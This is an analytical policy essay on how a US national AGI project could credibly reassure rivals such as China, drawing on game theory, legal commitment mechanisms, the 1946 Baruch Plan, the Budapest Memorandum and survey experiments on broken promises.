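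Installment costs fail for the same reason. Reducible costs can work, again provided that *m* is at least *V_D*, because A recovers the cost only if it keeps its promise. For example, a third party could hold American assets in escrow and return them if the United States keeps its promise. A foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes domination very hard or impossible, would remove the need for a penalty.

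The game therefore favors binding over informing. In the game's terms, Katzke and Futerman's doubt about promises between states is the claim that no realistic *m* could be as large as *V_D*.

### When power shifts

A penalty that would restrain a state today may be trivial to it by the time the penalty is due, if AGI has made the state far stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A trillion-dollar fine would be serious for the United States now, but perhaps not after its economy had grown many times over.

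A penalty also works only if someone imposes it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in the future, but a state that can impose its will on them no longer needs their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a United States that ruled others by force would lose the chance to prosper as a country they admired. They doubt this loss would be enough on its own.

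Powell explains why such shifts can cause war even when neither side is mistaken about anything. Suppose one state is weaker than its rival but expects to become stronger. To avoid a war now, it must promise its rival at least as much over the coming years as the rival could secure by fighting today. Once it is stronger, it can demand better terms and will want to break the promise. The rival foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage.

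In Powell's simplest version, this happens when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war and *d* is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. (Both states must also care enough about the future.) If a war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause one. A small or gradual change is not, because the rival would lose more by fighting than by accepting a slightly worse position.

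A national AGI project would be a deliberate investment, unlike economic growth, which a state cannot easily hide or halt. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarizes research with Alexandre Debs on power shifts that result from such investments. If a rival can see the investment clearly, its threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, so war occurs only when there is some uncertainty about what the state is doing. This supports openness, but it is awkward for supporters of a national project because openness would keep the peace by discouraging the project itself. To go ahead safely, the United States would have to let its rival see the project and also convince it that the project was not worth attacking.

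### When intentions change

A state's intentions may change with its leaders or its power, so proof of its present intentions is weak evidence of its later ones. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. It does not arise in most models of signaling, where a state stays either restrained or aggressive throughout. A new president may want different things from the last one, and the same president may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. Past behavior is a poor guide because no official has ever had so much power.

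Patell and Guest add this possibility to their game by supposing that a restrained A may turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. B then waits only if the probability of this change is at most *c* divided by *V_B*. With a loss of 10 from conflict and 100 from domination, the limit is 10 percent, which is hard to meet if AGI is several elections away.

A penalty larger than *V_D* would restrain a state whether it had turned aggressive or always been so. But later leaders might value domination more highly than anyone expected when the penalty was set. Even then, a penalty gives the rival some protection against new leaders, while evidence of the old leaders' good intentions gives it almost none.

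### How much belief is enough

The game assumes that A is certain to gain a decisive advantage. In the earlier example, B was less sure. It gave even odds that such an advantage is possible, that A's project would get it first, and that A would abuse it, which put the risk of domination at 12.5 percent. B waited because it would have lost 20 by attacking. If the loss from attacking is only 10 (also an invented number), the highest risk B will accept falls to 10 percent, so it attacks.

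Now suppose A offers an assurance that B thinks has only a 30 percent chance of stopping an aggressive A. B's estimate of the chance of abuse falls from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the total risk falls to 8.75 percent. B waits, even though it thinks the assurance would probably fail to stop an aggressive A.

An assurance that is good enough to prevent a war may not be good enough to prevent sabotage. Suppose B could sabotage the project instead of attacking, at a loss to itself of 2 and with a one-in-four chance of stopping the project. B's expected loss from waiting is 8.75, and sabotage would reduce that by a quarter, or slightly more than 2, so B would still have a reason to try it.

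Both the game and the example leave out a good deal. In the game, an attack always stops A's project, which Mazarr would dispute. B has no AGI project of its own, and it cannot copy A's work or bargain with A. B also knows the exact size of the penalty, while a real government would have to guess how much a future president would suffer for breaking a promise. If there is no war, A either dominates B or leaves it alone. In reality, the United States might keep a promise not to destroy the Chinese state and still use AGI to get its way over Taiwan, and Beijing might consider that worth fighting over.

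B also knows when A's advantage will arrive. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states cannot judge each other's capabilities. If she is right, B could attack because it misread A's progress, even if it understood A's promises perfectly.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. The outcome gets worse when Root adds powerful new weapons, preemptive strikes or repeated rounds, even though repetition often helps states keep promises by letting each punish the other in the next round. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes growing dangers to both sides, such as the misuse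 of AI or a loss of control over it. Assurances may therefore work better if both governments also fear the technology.

### The assurance dilemma

A government that promised not to use AGI against its rivals would probably also threaten to retaliate if they attacked the project, and the threat can make the promise less credible. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the assurance dilemma. What a state does to make its threats credible undermines its assurance that it will spare a target that complies. If a state builds up its forces to show that it can punish disobedience, the target may conclude that it will be punished whether or not it complies.

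*Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (Pauly, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of assurance a state can give an adversary. Reassurance means "I mean you no harm." Coercive assurance accompanies a threat and means "if you comply, I will not harm you." A national AGI project would need both, and its success would make both harder to make credible. As a state grows stronger, its threats become more credible, but its target has less reason to trust that complying will keep it safe.

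*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's 2025 book *The Art of Coercion*, describes how Iraq destroyed its weapons programs and admitted inspectors in the 1990s, after the Gulf War, but never told the whole truth about its past work. Its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the economic sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. He saw no reason to keep cooperating, even though the threat against him was severe and he believed it.

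Pauly gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. The coercing state may have other demands. South Africa's white government thought that giving up nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions, because foreign governments also wanted an end to apartheid. Another hostile state may punish the target anyway, or a concession may reveal something that invites new threats. China could similarly doubt an American offer concerning AGI. It might expect Washington to keep its chip export controls for other reasons, however China behaved toward the American project.

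A state can solve some of these problems. It can separate its demands, so that the target gets some relief for meeting one of them, and it can restrain allies that might spoil a deal. It can also show the target how much it already knows, so that the target has less to fear from admitting the truth. For example, the United States and Britain shared intelligence with Libya about its purchases on the nuclear black market, and Muammar Qaddafi agreed in 2003 to give up his nuclear program, though American and British airpower helped to overthrow him in 2011.

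Libya's Qaddafi was suspicious throughout but made the deal anyway, which fits Pauly's conclusion that an assurance can work without being perfectly credible. But North Korea now cites Libya as a reason never to give up its own weapons. Iran made a nuclear deal in 2015 despite what had happened to Qaddafi, but Pauly writes that it was no longer willing to make another after the first Trump administration broke that deal and restored sanctions. A broken assurance can therefore make it harder to reach agreement through later ones, including assurances about AGI.

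### Legal form and the cost of reversal

The US government could make the same promise in a speech, an executive order, a statute or a treaty. The choice affects who would have to agree before the United States could take the promise back.

An assurance given in a speech has no legal force, so a president who reverses it loses only reputation. An executive order binds federal agencies, but any president can revoke it with another order. Revoking it may still take work that a rival might notice, such as dismantling procedures the order set up to monitor how agencies use AI. A statute is harder to undo because Congress has to pass a new law and either get the president's signature or override a veto with two-thirds of both chambers. A later majority can still repeal it, and Powell lists the inability of one Congress to bind another among the causes of commitment problems.

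Treaties are the hardest assurances to make, since two-thirds of the senators voting must consent, but not always the hardest to leave. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, and the treaty ended six months later without a vote in Congress. The nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty under American law, and President Trump left it on his own authority. A statute may therefore protect a promise from a new president better than a treaty does, although a treaty also gives foreign governments a legal claim. Congress could combine the two by forbidding withdrawal from the treaty without its consent, but the courts might not enforce such a law.

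Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes institutions that create commitments from those that serve as costly signals. A treaty can do both. The effort of getting it through the Senate is evidence of what the current government wants, and the resulting obligations make it harder to act otherwise. In Patell and Guest's game, only the obligations would restrain an aggressive state, because an aggressive government would also make the effort to get a treaty approved if that prevented an attack.

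A president may be able to get around a law without repealing it. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities." Patell and Guest find a similar gap in a 2014 bill that would have required the president to consult Congress about significant conflicts. The bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack with AI-enabled weapons might involve no troops and end much sooner. A president who can break a promise in secret may face no consequences for it. Patell and Guest warn that exceptions in the law on covert action could keep most members of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

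Writing an assurance into law protects it better against a change of leadership than against a shift in the balance of power. A statute can slow a new president who never agreed with the promise, and a public fight over repeal would give other countries some warning. It would do less to restrain a government that had a decisive advantage and broad support at home for using it. But unlike foreign governments, Congress and the courts do not automatically become weaker enforcers when the United States becomes stronger than its rivals, unless the people who control the AGI also use it to escape their oversight.

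### Four questions for every commitment

A rival that wanted to judge an American commitment could ask four questions about it.

1. **Can the rival observe it?** B waits only because it sees the penalty that A has accepted. It must also be able to notice when A breaks the promise, or A may never pay.
2. **What does breaking it cost?** A penalty at least as large as the gain from domination would restrain even an aggressive state. A smaller one may be enough if the rival already doubts that domination is possible or likely.
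3. **Would it survive a shift in power or leadership?** The penalty has to matter to a state that AGI has made much stronger, and to leaders who had no part in the promise.
4. **Could a dishonest state offer it too?** If so, the offer says nothing about the state's intentions. The commitment may still work, but only through the cost of breaking it or because it makes domination harder.

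## The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to the United Nations, and it became known as the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb three years later. The plan is the closest precedent for an American assurance about AGI, because the United States had to win its main rival's trust while it still led in a dangerous new technology.

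### An international owner for dangerous work

The plan began as a State Department report. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on international control of atomic energy. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, did the technical work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, taught the other consultants how atomic energy worked and wrote much of the report.

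Making nuclear fuel and making a bomb begin with the same steps, so a country could build plants for peaceful purposes and later use them to make weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, reports that the consultants thought inspection alone could not prevent this. They proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onward and carry out every dangerous activity itself. Countries could still have power plants and do peaceful research, but under license and with fuel from the Authority.

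International ownership would also make inspection easier. An inspector who found a national plant for separating uranium would not have to work out what its owners intended, because only the Authority could lawfully run one. Baruch later made this point in his speech to the UN, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), when he said that a dangerous plant in anyone else's hands would be "an unambiguous danger signal."

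In case the plan failed, the consultants also proposed that the Authority spread its plants among several countries, so that no country could gain a great advantage by seizing the ones on its soil. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history prepared for Congress, they estimated that a country would need about a year after such a seizure to build enough bombs to pose a serious threat. Other countries could use that year to go to war with conventional weapons. The report relied too heavily on another safeguard, "denaturing," which meant mixing something into nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs. Scientists soon criticized the idea as impractical, and it never worked as the consultants had hoped.

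Acheson's committee insisted that the consultants say in what order all this should happen. One member, the science administrator Vannevar Bush, argued that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviets stronger. The consultants feared that a timetable would imply distrust and make the plan look American rather than international, but they gave in and added a general discussion of stages. A survey of raw materials would come first. Acheson's covering letter left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

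### Baruch's changes

President Truman named Baruch as his negotiator in March 1946, the month the report came out. Baruch was 75, had advised presidents of both parties and had the confidence of Congress. He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He filled his delegation with friends who knew little about atomic matters.

Baruch kept the Authority but gave private companies a larger role in mining and refining. His main addition was punishment. On June 14 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which had 12 member countries, that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment." His list of violations included possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants and interfering with its work. Baruch wanted to remove the veto that the UN Charter gave each of the five permanent members of the Security Council over such punishments.

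Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the sanctions. They accepted that their own plan provided only a warning, but did not think any plan could provide complete security. Removing the veto also reversed American policy. The United States had wanted a veto for itself when it helped write the Charter, because it would not let other countries order American forces into action.

Several critics thought the veto hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that if one country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they chose, even by going to war. But Baruch had told the public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise. In the terms of the signaling literature, he had tied his hands, but he had committed himself to a demand on the Soviet Union rather than to a promise by the United States.

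The United States promised to stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the Authority its knowledge of how to make them. It would do these things only after a system of control was in effective operation, with punishments in place, and Baruch gave no dates.

Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of steps a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium and thorium early, and the United States could then withdraw having given up little. They count the resource survey among Baruch's changes, but Wu shows that the Acheson-Lilienthal report had already put it first. The imbalance was therefore already in that more idealistic plan, which Baruch later made tougher.

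### The Soviet objections and counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on June 19 with a proposal that reversed the Baruch Plan's order. Countries would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months. They would set up a system to check compliance only after that. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

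| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Survey and control of raw materials | Treaty with penalties, then survey and control of raw materials | Treaty banning atomic weapons |
| Who runs dangerous plants | International authority | International authority | National governments |
| When the American bombs go | At a late stage, with no date | After control is working | Within three months |
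| Punishment | Not covered | Fixed in advance | National laws, with sanctions to follow |
| Veto over punishment | Not covered | No | Yes |

The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition. Soviet officials also distrusted the proposed Authority, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any controlling body would in reality be American. (China might object to Forethought's international AGI project on the same grounds.)

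Inspection itself would have endangered the Soviet Union, because foreign inspectors would learn where its mines and laboratories were, and the United States could use that knowledge to bomb them. Generals such as Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz favored using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan or suffer atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the United States could have carried out an effective strike in those years, partly because it did not know where the targets were, which inspections would have revealed.

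Gromyko's terms were no easier for Washington to accept. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs relying only on a promise, and Soviet negotiators admitted that nothing guaranteed a second agreement on control. When they did discuss inspection, they offered periodic visits to declared sites and almost nothing on hidden ones. The historian Joseph Nogee thought their proposals amounted to a few principles and "no plan at all."

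### Why neither side would go first

Each government was asking the other to take the first large risk. Suppose the Soviet Union counted the exposure of its mines and laboratories as a loss of 30 and the end of the American monopoly as a gain of 100. If *r* is the probability that the United States would then give up its monopoly, going first is worth 100*r* − 30 to the Soviet Union, so it should agree only if *r* is above 30 percent.

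Under the sequence Gromyko proposed, the United States would give up its bombs before inspection began. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it counted the loss of its bombs as 60 and dependable inspection of the Soviet Union as a gain of 100. It would then have to be more than 60 percent sure that inspection would follow. Both countries would prefer a completed agreement to none, the United States by 40 and the Soviet Union by 70, but neither might be willing to go first.

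The usual remedy is to take small steps in turn, so that each side risks little at a time. This was hard to arrange in 1946 because an attacker can use the location of a uranium mine as soon as he learns it, and the United States would have kept much of its advantage until it gave up its last few bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection that would have given Washington enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's existence.

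### Stalemate while both sides worked on bombs

The Soviet position softened slightly in the fall, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, in which the historian David Holloway examines cables from Stalin's files. Skobel'tsyn warned his superiors in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any kind of verification. In November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. But Molotov placed these bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

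At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Commission approved a report that largely followed the American proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Security Council, which could not act over a Soviet veto, sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. That year the Soviet Union suggested that an inspection body might decide some questions by majority vote, but the Americans held to their original demand. Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official, who thought they should have explored the offer. The Commission admitted in its third report, in May 1948, that it had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, and the talks ended that November.

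Neither government had paused its own work. In July 1946, within weeks of Baruch's speech, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll to study their effects on warships. Zaidi and Dafoe connect these tests with rivalry between the American armed services, but the explosions can hardly have reassured Moscow. The American stockpile grew from about seven bombs at the end of 1946 to 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, was also secretly trying to gain control of the world's uranium supply, which Baruch proposed to place under the Authority.

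Stalin had begun a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project with the British team, helped by passing the project's secrets to Moscow. The Soviet secret police also translated the Smyth Report, the official American account of how the bomb was made, and printed 30,000 copies. In 1946 Soviet scientists were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. An agreement that year would have stopped them well short of a bomb, while the Americans would have kept theirs for an unknown number of years.

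### Whether the offer was sincere

The Acheson-Lilienthal report seems to have been a sincere proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that its drafters believed the plan could work, and their reluctance to imply distrust of the Soviet Union would be odd in propaganda. Baruch at first wanted to go further and propose abolishing all major weapons, and Byrnes had to limit him to atomic energy.

There is also a good case that American leaders expected a refusal and did not mind one. The historian Shane Maddock is associated with the view that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy." According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians largely agree that Baruch's team did not try harder for an agreement because it preferred no deal, which would leave the United States dominant in atomic weapons for decades. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope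 it had and was negotiating for propaganda. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm against the United States. This letter is weaker evidence, because it only restates the order of steps Baruch had already announced publicly.

The two readings can both be true if they describe different people. Oppenheimer wanted international control. Byrnes wanted it too for a while, but he also set up Acheson's committee to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress. Truman was interested early in 1946 but lost interest as his view of Soviet foreign policy hardened. Baruch would accept an agreement only on terms that required the United States to give up very little. Some of a government's officials may hope the other side accepts an offer while others hope it refuses, and the other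 side cannot know which group will be in charge when the government has to keep its promise.

The evidence on the Soviet side is clearer, and suggests that Moscow would not have given up its own bomb program. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, in October 1946 that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The Wilson Center article treats the Soviet proposals mainly as an attempt to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly by offering an alternative that sounded reasonable.

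A more generous American offer would therefore probably have failed as well. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. They think an agreement would have required a very different history, such as one in which Stalin died in 1945, the two countries were equal in military power, or their leaders worried much more about an arms race.

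### Weak support, secrecy and public opinion

Zaidi and Dafoe are struck that the idea got as far as it did. Officials who cared mainly about American power supported it, and it could not have become policy without them. But they supported it weakly. Some wanted credit with voters, and some expected to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. When the talks went badly, they had little reason to persist.

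Secrecy did further damage because it shielded mistakes from criticism. Groves usually told people that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. Bush and others had thought it could do so much sooner, but the rules that kept each part of the Manhattan Project ignorant of the rest stifled their objections. The forecast mattered because a government that expects a monopoly to last 20 years will concede little to avoid an arms race. Secrecy also misled the Americans about their own strength. One war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, far more than the country had, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the true number in 1947.

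About 70 percent of Americans told pollsters in September 1945 that they did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long. In October only 17 percent favored control through the Security Council, while 67 percent liked the idea of the great powers simply agreeing never to use atomic bombs in war. Public pressure helped commit Truman to international control before he had obtained anything in return. In February 1946 the press reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada, a story that may have come from Groves, and support for cooperation fell sharply.

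Voters may not enforce an assurance, because a single spy scandal can persuade them that keeping it would be foolish.

### How the offer fares on the four questions

The American promise was weak during the transition and would have become much stronger by the end of it.

The Soviet Union could easily have observed some of the later steps, such as the Authority taking over the huge plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would have had more trouble accounting for the bombs, because if the president did not know how many there were, a foreign inspector could not have been confident of finding them all.

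If the United States had broken its promise to disarm while the plan was still being carried out, it would have suffered little beyond some damage to its reputation. Once the plan was complete, the United States would have had to openly seize the Authority's plants to rearm, and other countries could have seized the plants on their own soil too. That comes close to a foreclosure guarantee, but the Soviet Union would have had to trust the United States for years before getting one.

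The American lead would also have grown during those years if the Soviet Union had stopped its program while American factories went on making bombs, so the United States would have had a larger lead to surrender at the end. A new president might have been in office by then, and Congress would have had a say, because Baruch had made the whole commitment subject to American constitutional processes.

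A government that intended to keep its monopoly could have made the same offer, since the early steps required it to give up so little. Halting bomb production during the talks would have been a more convincing signal. Lindsay concluded after talking with Sobolev that a halt would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection. He may have been right about Stalin, but the United States never tried a halt.

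### What carries over to AGI

The sequencing problem would return if the United States asked China to open its data centers to inspectors before accepting comparable limits itself. A list of Chinese computing facilities would help the United States check compliance, but also plan sabotage. Like the Soviet Union in 1946, China would be asked to make an irreversible concession in exchange for a promise that the United States would reciprocate later.

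Baruch offered to give up the weapon at the end of the process, whereas most proposed assurances about AGI would leave the project in American hands and so offer a rival less. The timing is better for AGI, because a national project could bind itself before it had any decisive advantage to surrender. In 1946 the United States already had the bomb and had used it twice.

Zaidi and Dafoe list many other differences. Governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI. A national project would put more of the work under government control, but an AI counterpart of the Authority would still have to take over part of a large and valuable industry, while Baruch's needed to take over only a few plants. Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do, while the dangers of AI are harder to see and the evidence for them is more theoretical. A country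 that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

The present may be more favorable to a deal in one respect. American officials in 1946 thought the Soviet Union was far behind, so they saw little need to bargain. China is a much closer second in AI. Near equality would let the two sides exchange similar concessions, and Zaidi and Dafoe include equal power among the conditions that might have made a deal possible in 1946. But near equality might also lead each side to believe it could still win.

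Verification would be harder for AI than for atomic weapons. Baruch called control of raw materials a keystone of his plan, because nobody could make a bomb without uranium or thorium and rich deposits were few. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, but businesses everywhere use them for ordinary purposes. Disarmament would also be harder to prove. Inspectors can dismantle a bomb and put its fuel under guard, but a laboratory that deletes a model in front of them may have kept a copy. New inspection methods may partly solve these problems.

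Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into the outcome, because it is a single case and one large shock could have changed it. They also had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side. The case is better evidence of how such negotiations can fail than of how likely they are to fail.

### New calls for a Baruch Plan

Rufo Guerreschi founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in 2024 to promote a treaty between the United States and China that would prevent superintelligence and grave misuse of AI while limiting the concentration of power and wealth. The coalition has brought together ten nongovernmental organizations and is trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump to lead such an effort with Xi Jinping. Guerreschi says that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, are among the prominent people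 who have spoken well of the Baruch Plan as a model without joining the coalition.

Guerreschi says the coalition can succeed where Truman failed by using a better method of making treaties. The history gives only limited support for this. Better methods might have avoided Baruch's fixation on the veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. A new plan would also have to solve the sequencing problem, because two leaders persuaded to want a treaty would still have to settle which of them takes the first risk.

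Other writers use the precedent to argue for more limited measures. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology. It also concludes that the best people can negotiate in good faith and still achieve nothing, which is too kind to the negotiators of 1946. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It contrasts the plan with the later SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear forces while remaining rivals, and recommends designing AI agreements that make it easier for governments to cede authority.

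Partial measures have some historical support. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits the Baruch Plan with a legacy in nuclear safeguards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal, has promoted and inspected civilian nuclear work since 1957. But the agency never took control of any country's nuclear weapons. It has done more to restrain countries without nuclear weapons than to protect them from the countries that have them. A similar body for AI might slow the spread of dangerous systems while leaving China with little protection against an American AGI.

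## Declared purposes and limits on military use

A government that wanted to reassure its rivals would probably start by announcing what its AGI was for. It could emphasize civilian goals such as curing diseases, describe its military goals as defensive, and promise not to dominate other countries. Patell and Guest suggest publicly vowing to use powerful AI only in ways that leave other states' sovereignty intact.

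The United States has made similar promises before. The UN Charter forbids it to use force against another state's territory or independence, and in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 the American and Chinese governments declared that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region. If the United States repeated these promises for AGI, officials who later wanted to use it for conquest would have to break a recent and specific commitment. But a government that was planning conquest could just as easily publish the same declaration, so the declaration alone would give rivals little evidence of American intentions.

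The wording also matters because Beijing, which considers Taiwan part of China, might regard American help in defending the island as a violation of Chinese sovereignty, while Washington would insist that it had kept its word. A narrower promise never to use AGI to end another state's existence would leave less room for dispute and would cover the danger most likely to provoke a war, but it would leave China open to blackmail over everything else. Patell and Guest see a risk for the United States as well, because once it shows that it can bind itself, adversaries may press it to accept commitments that it ought to refuse.

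When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained on Ukrainian soil, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's sovereignty and borders and not to use force against it, and by 1996 Ukraine had sent the last warheads to Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

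The memorandum contained no penalty for breaking it. The signatories had to consult one another if questions arose, and to seek help from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, only if Ukraine faced nuclear aggression. In March 2014 Vladimir Putin, who had not been in power in 1994, excused the breach by suggesting that Ukraine's revolution had produced a new state with which Russia had signed nothing. Western sanctions did not make him withdraw. Ukraine could not easily have used the warheads, so it may have given up less than people often suppose, but it could not get them back when Russia broke its promise. China would face the same difficulty if it slowed its AI work in exchange for an American declaration, because it could not recover the lost time.

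### Whether anyone punishes a broken promise

Researchers have used survey experiments to test whether a government would face consequences for breaking a public promise. Participants read slightly different versions of an imaginary crisis and answer the same questions.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), asked 1,028 American adults to imagine advising their government in a future dispute. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China's leader looks forward to peaceful relations if Washington agrees, but China will put pressure on American forces in the area if Washington refuses.

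The researchers randomly varied two facts. Participants read that either China or the United States was the stronger military power in the region. They also read either that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands, or that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Participants then judged whether China would challenge American forces even if the United States gave in.

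A record of restraint raised participants' average trust in China's promise from about 1.7 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Chinese military superiority lowered it by about 0.2. A good record also made participants about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand, and it did not make China's threats less believable. These results are encouraging for a powerful state, which can earn trust without appearing weak. But even a good record left average trust near the middle of the scale, and it explained only about 2 percent of the variation in answers. The experiment also concerned a regional advantage, whereas AGI might give a state a far larger one.

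An experiment cited by Patell and Guest tested how breaking a promise affects a country's reputation. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. This information reduced the share of participants likely to believe the country's future commitments by 18 percentage points for China and 5 for Japan. The drop for Japan was small enough to be due to chance, although a finer four-point scale did show a modest loss of trust (0.16 points, compared with 0.40 for China).

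Participants were more willing to forgive an ally than a rival. If people in other countries are similar, the Chinese public would judge a broken American promise harshly, but America's allies would tend to excuse it, and the United States has more to lose from its allies' disapproval. The punishment was also mild. The experiment included four other measures for each of the two countries, such as trust in its government and willingness to work with it, and only three of these eight comparisons showed a clear effect.

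Evidence is mixed on whether American voters would punish their own president for breaking an assurance. Cebul and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Levy and others, which found that leaders lose support when they enter a conflict after promising to stay out, but a later attempt to replicate that result failed. Other experiments deal with threats, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to assurances. *Is There a Trump Effect?* describes one from the 2016 presidential transition, in which Republicans and Democrats were equally critical of Donald Trump for making a threat and backing down, so party loyalty may protect a president less than one might expect. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) surveyed 1,404 people in the United States and found that the public in a threatened country recognizes that a foreign leader would suffer politically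 at home for backing down. This finding helps the case for public promises.

None of these experiments tested a broken promise that brought the country lasting supremacy. The results make it likely that breaking a promise carries some penalty, but they give no reason to think the penalty would be as large as the gain from such supremacy.

A reputation for restraint is also slow to build and easy to lose. Cebul and colleagues give the example of the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and bound Germany to its neighbors with treaties. His restraint delayed an alliance between France and Russia for decades, until his successors undermined that restraint. When American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea in October 1950, Mao Zedong took this as proof of aggressive intentions and dismissed the American promises of restraint that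 followed.

### A promise not to strike first

A government could make its declaration more specific by ruling out particular military operations. One proposal is a no-first-strike policy. Patell and Guest use "first strike" to mean a preemptive attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A president could adopt the policy in a national security memorandum (a directive to federal agencies) or in the standing rules that tell the American military when it may use force.

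The United States has never adopted a general policy against using nuclear weapons first, partly because its allies rely on the threat of first use for their defense. A no-first-strike policy would prohibit only attacks meant to disarm an enemy, so the United States could still use a nuclear weapon first against an invading army. The prohibition would include non-nuclear attacks that nuclear policy leaves out, such as a cyberattack that disabled a rival's missiles.

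The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, but it may not apply to everything that AGI makes possible. A missile designed by an AI system, for example, might contain no AI. Patell and Guest therefore also suggest a promise to use secretly developed, AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression.

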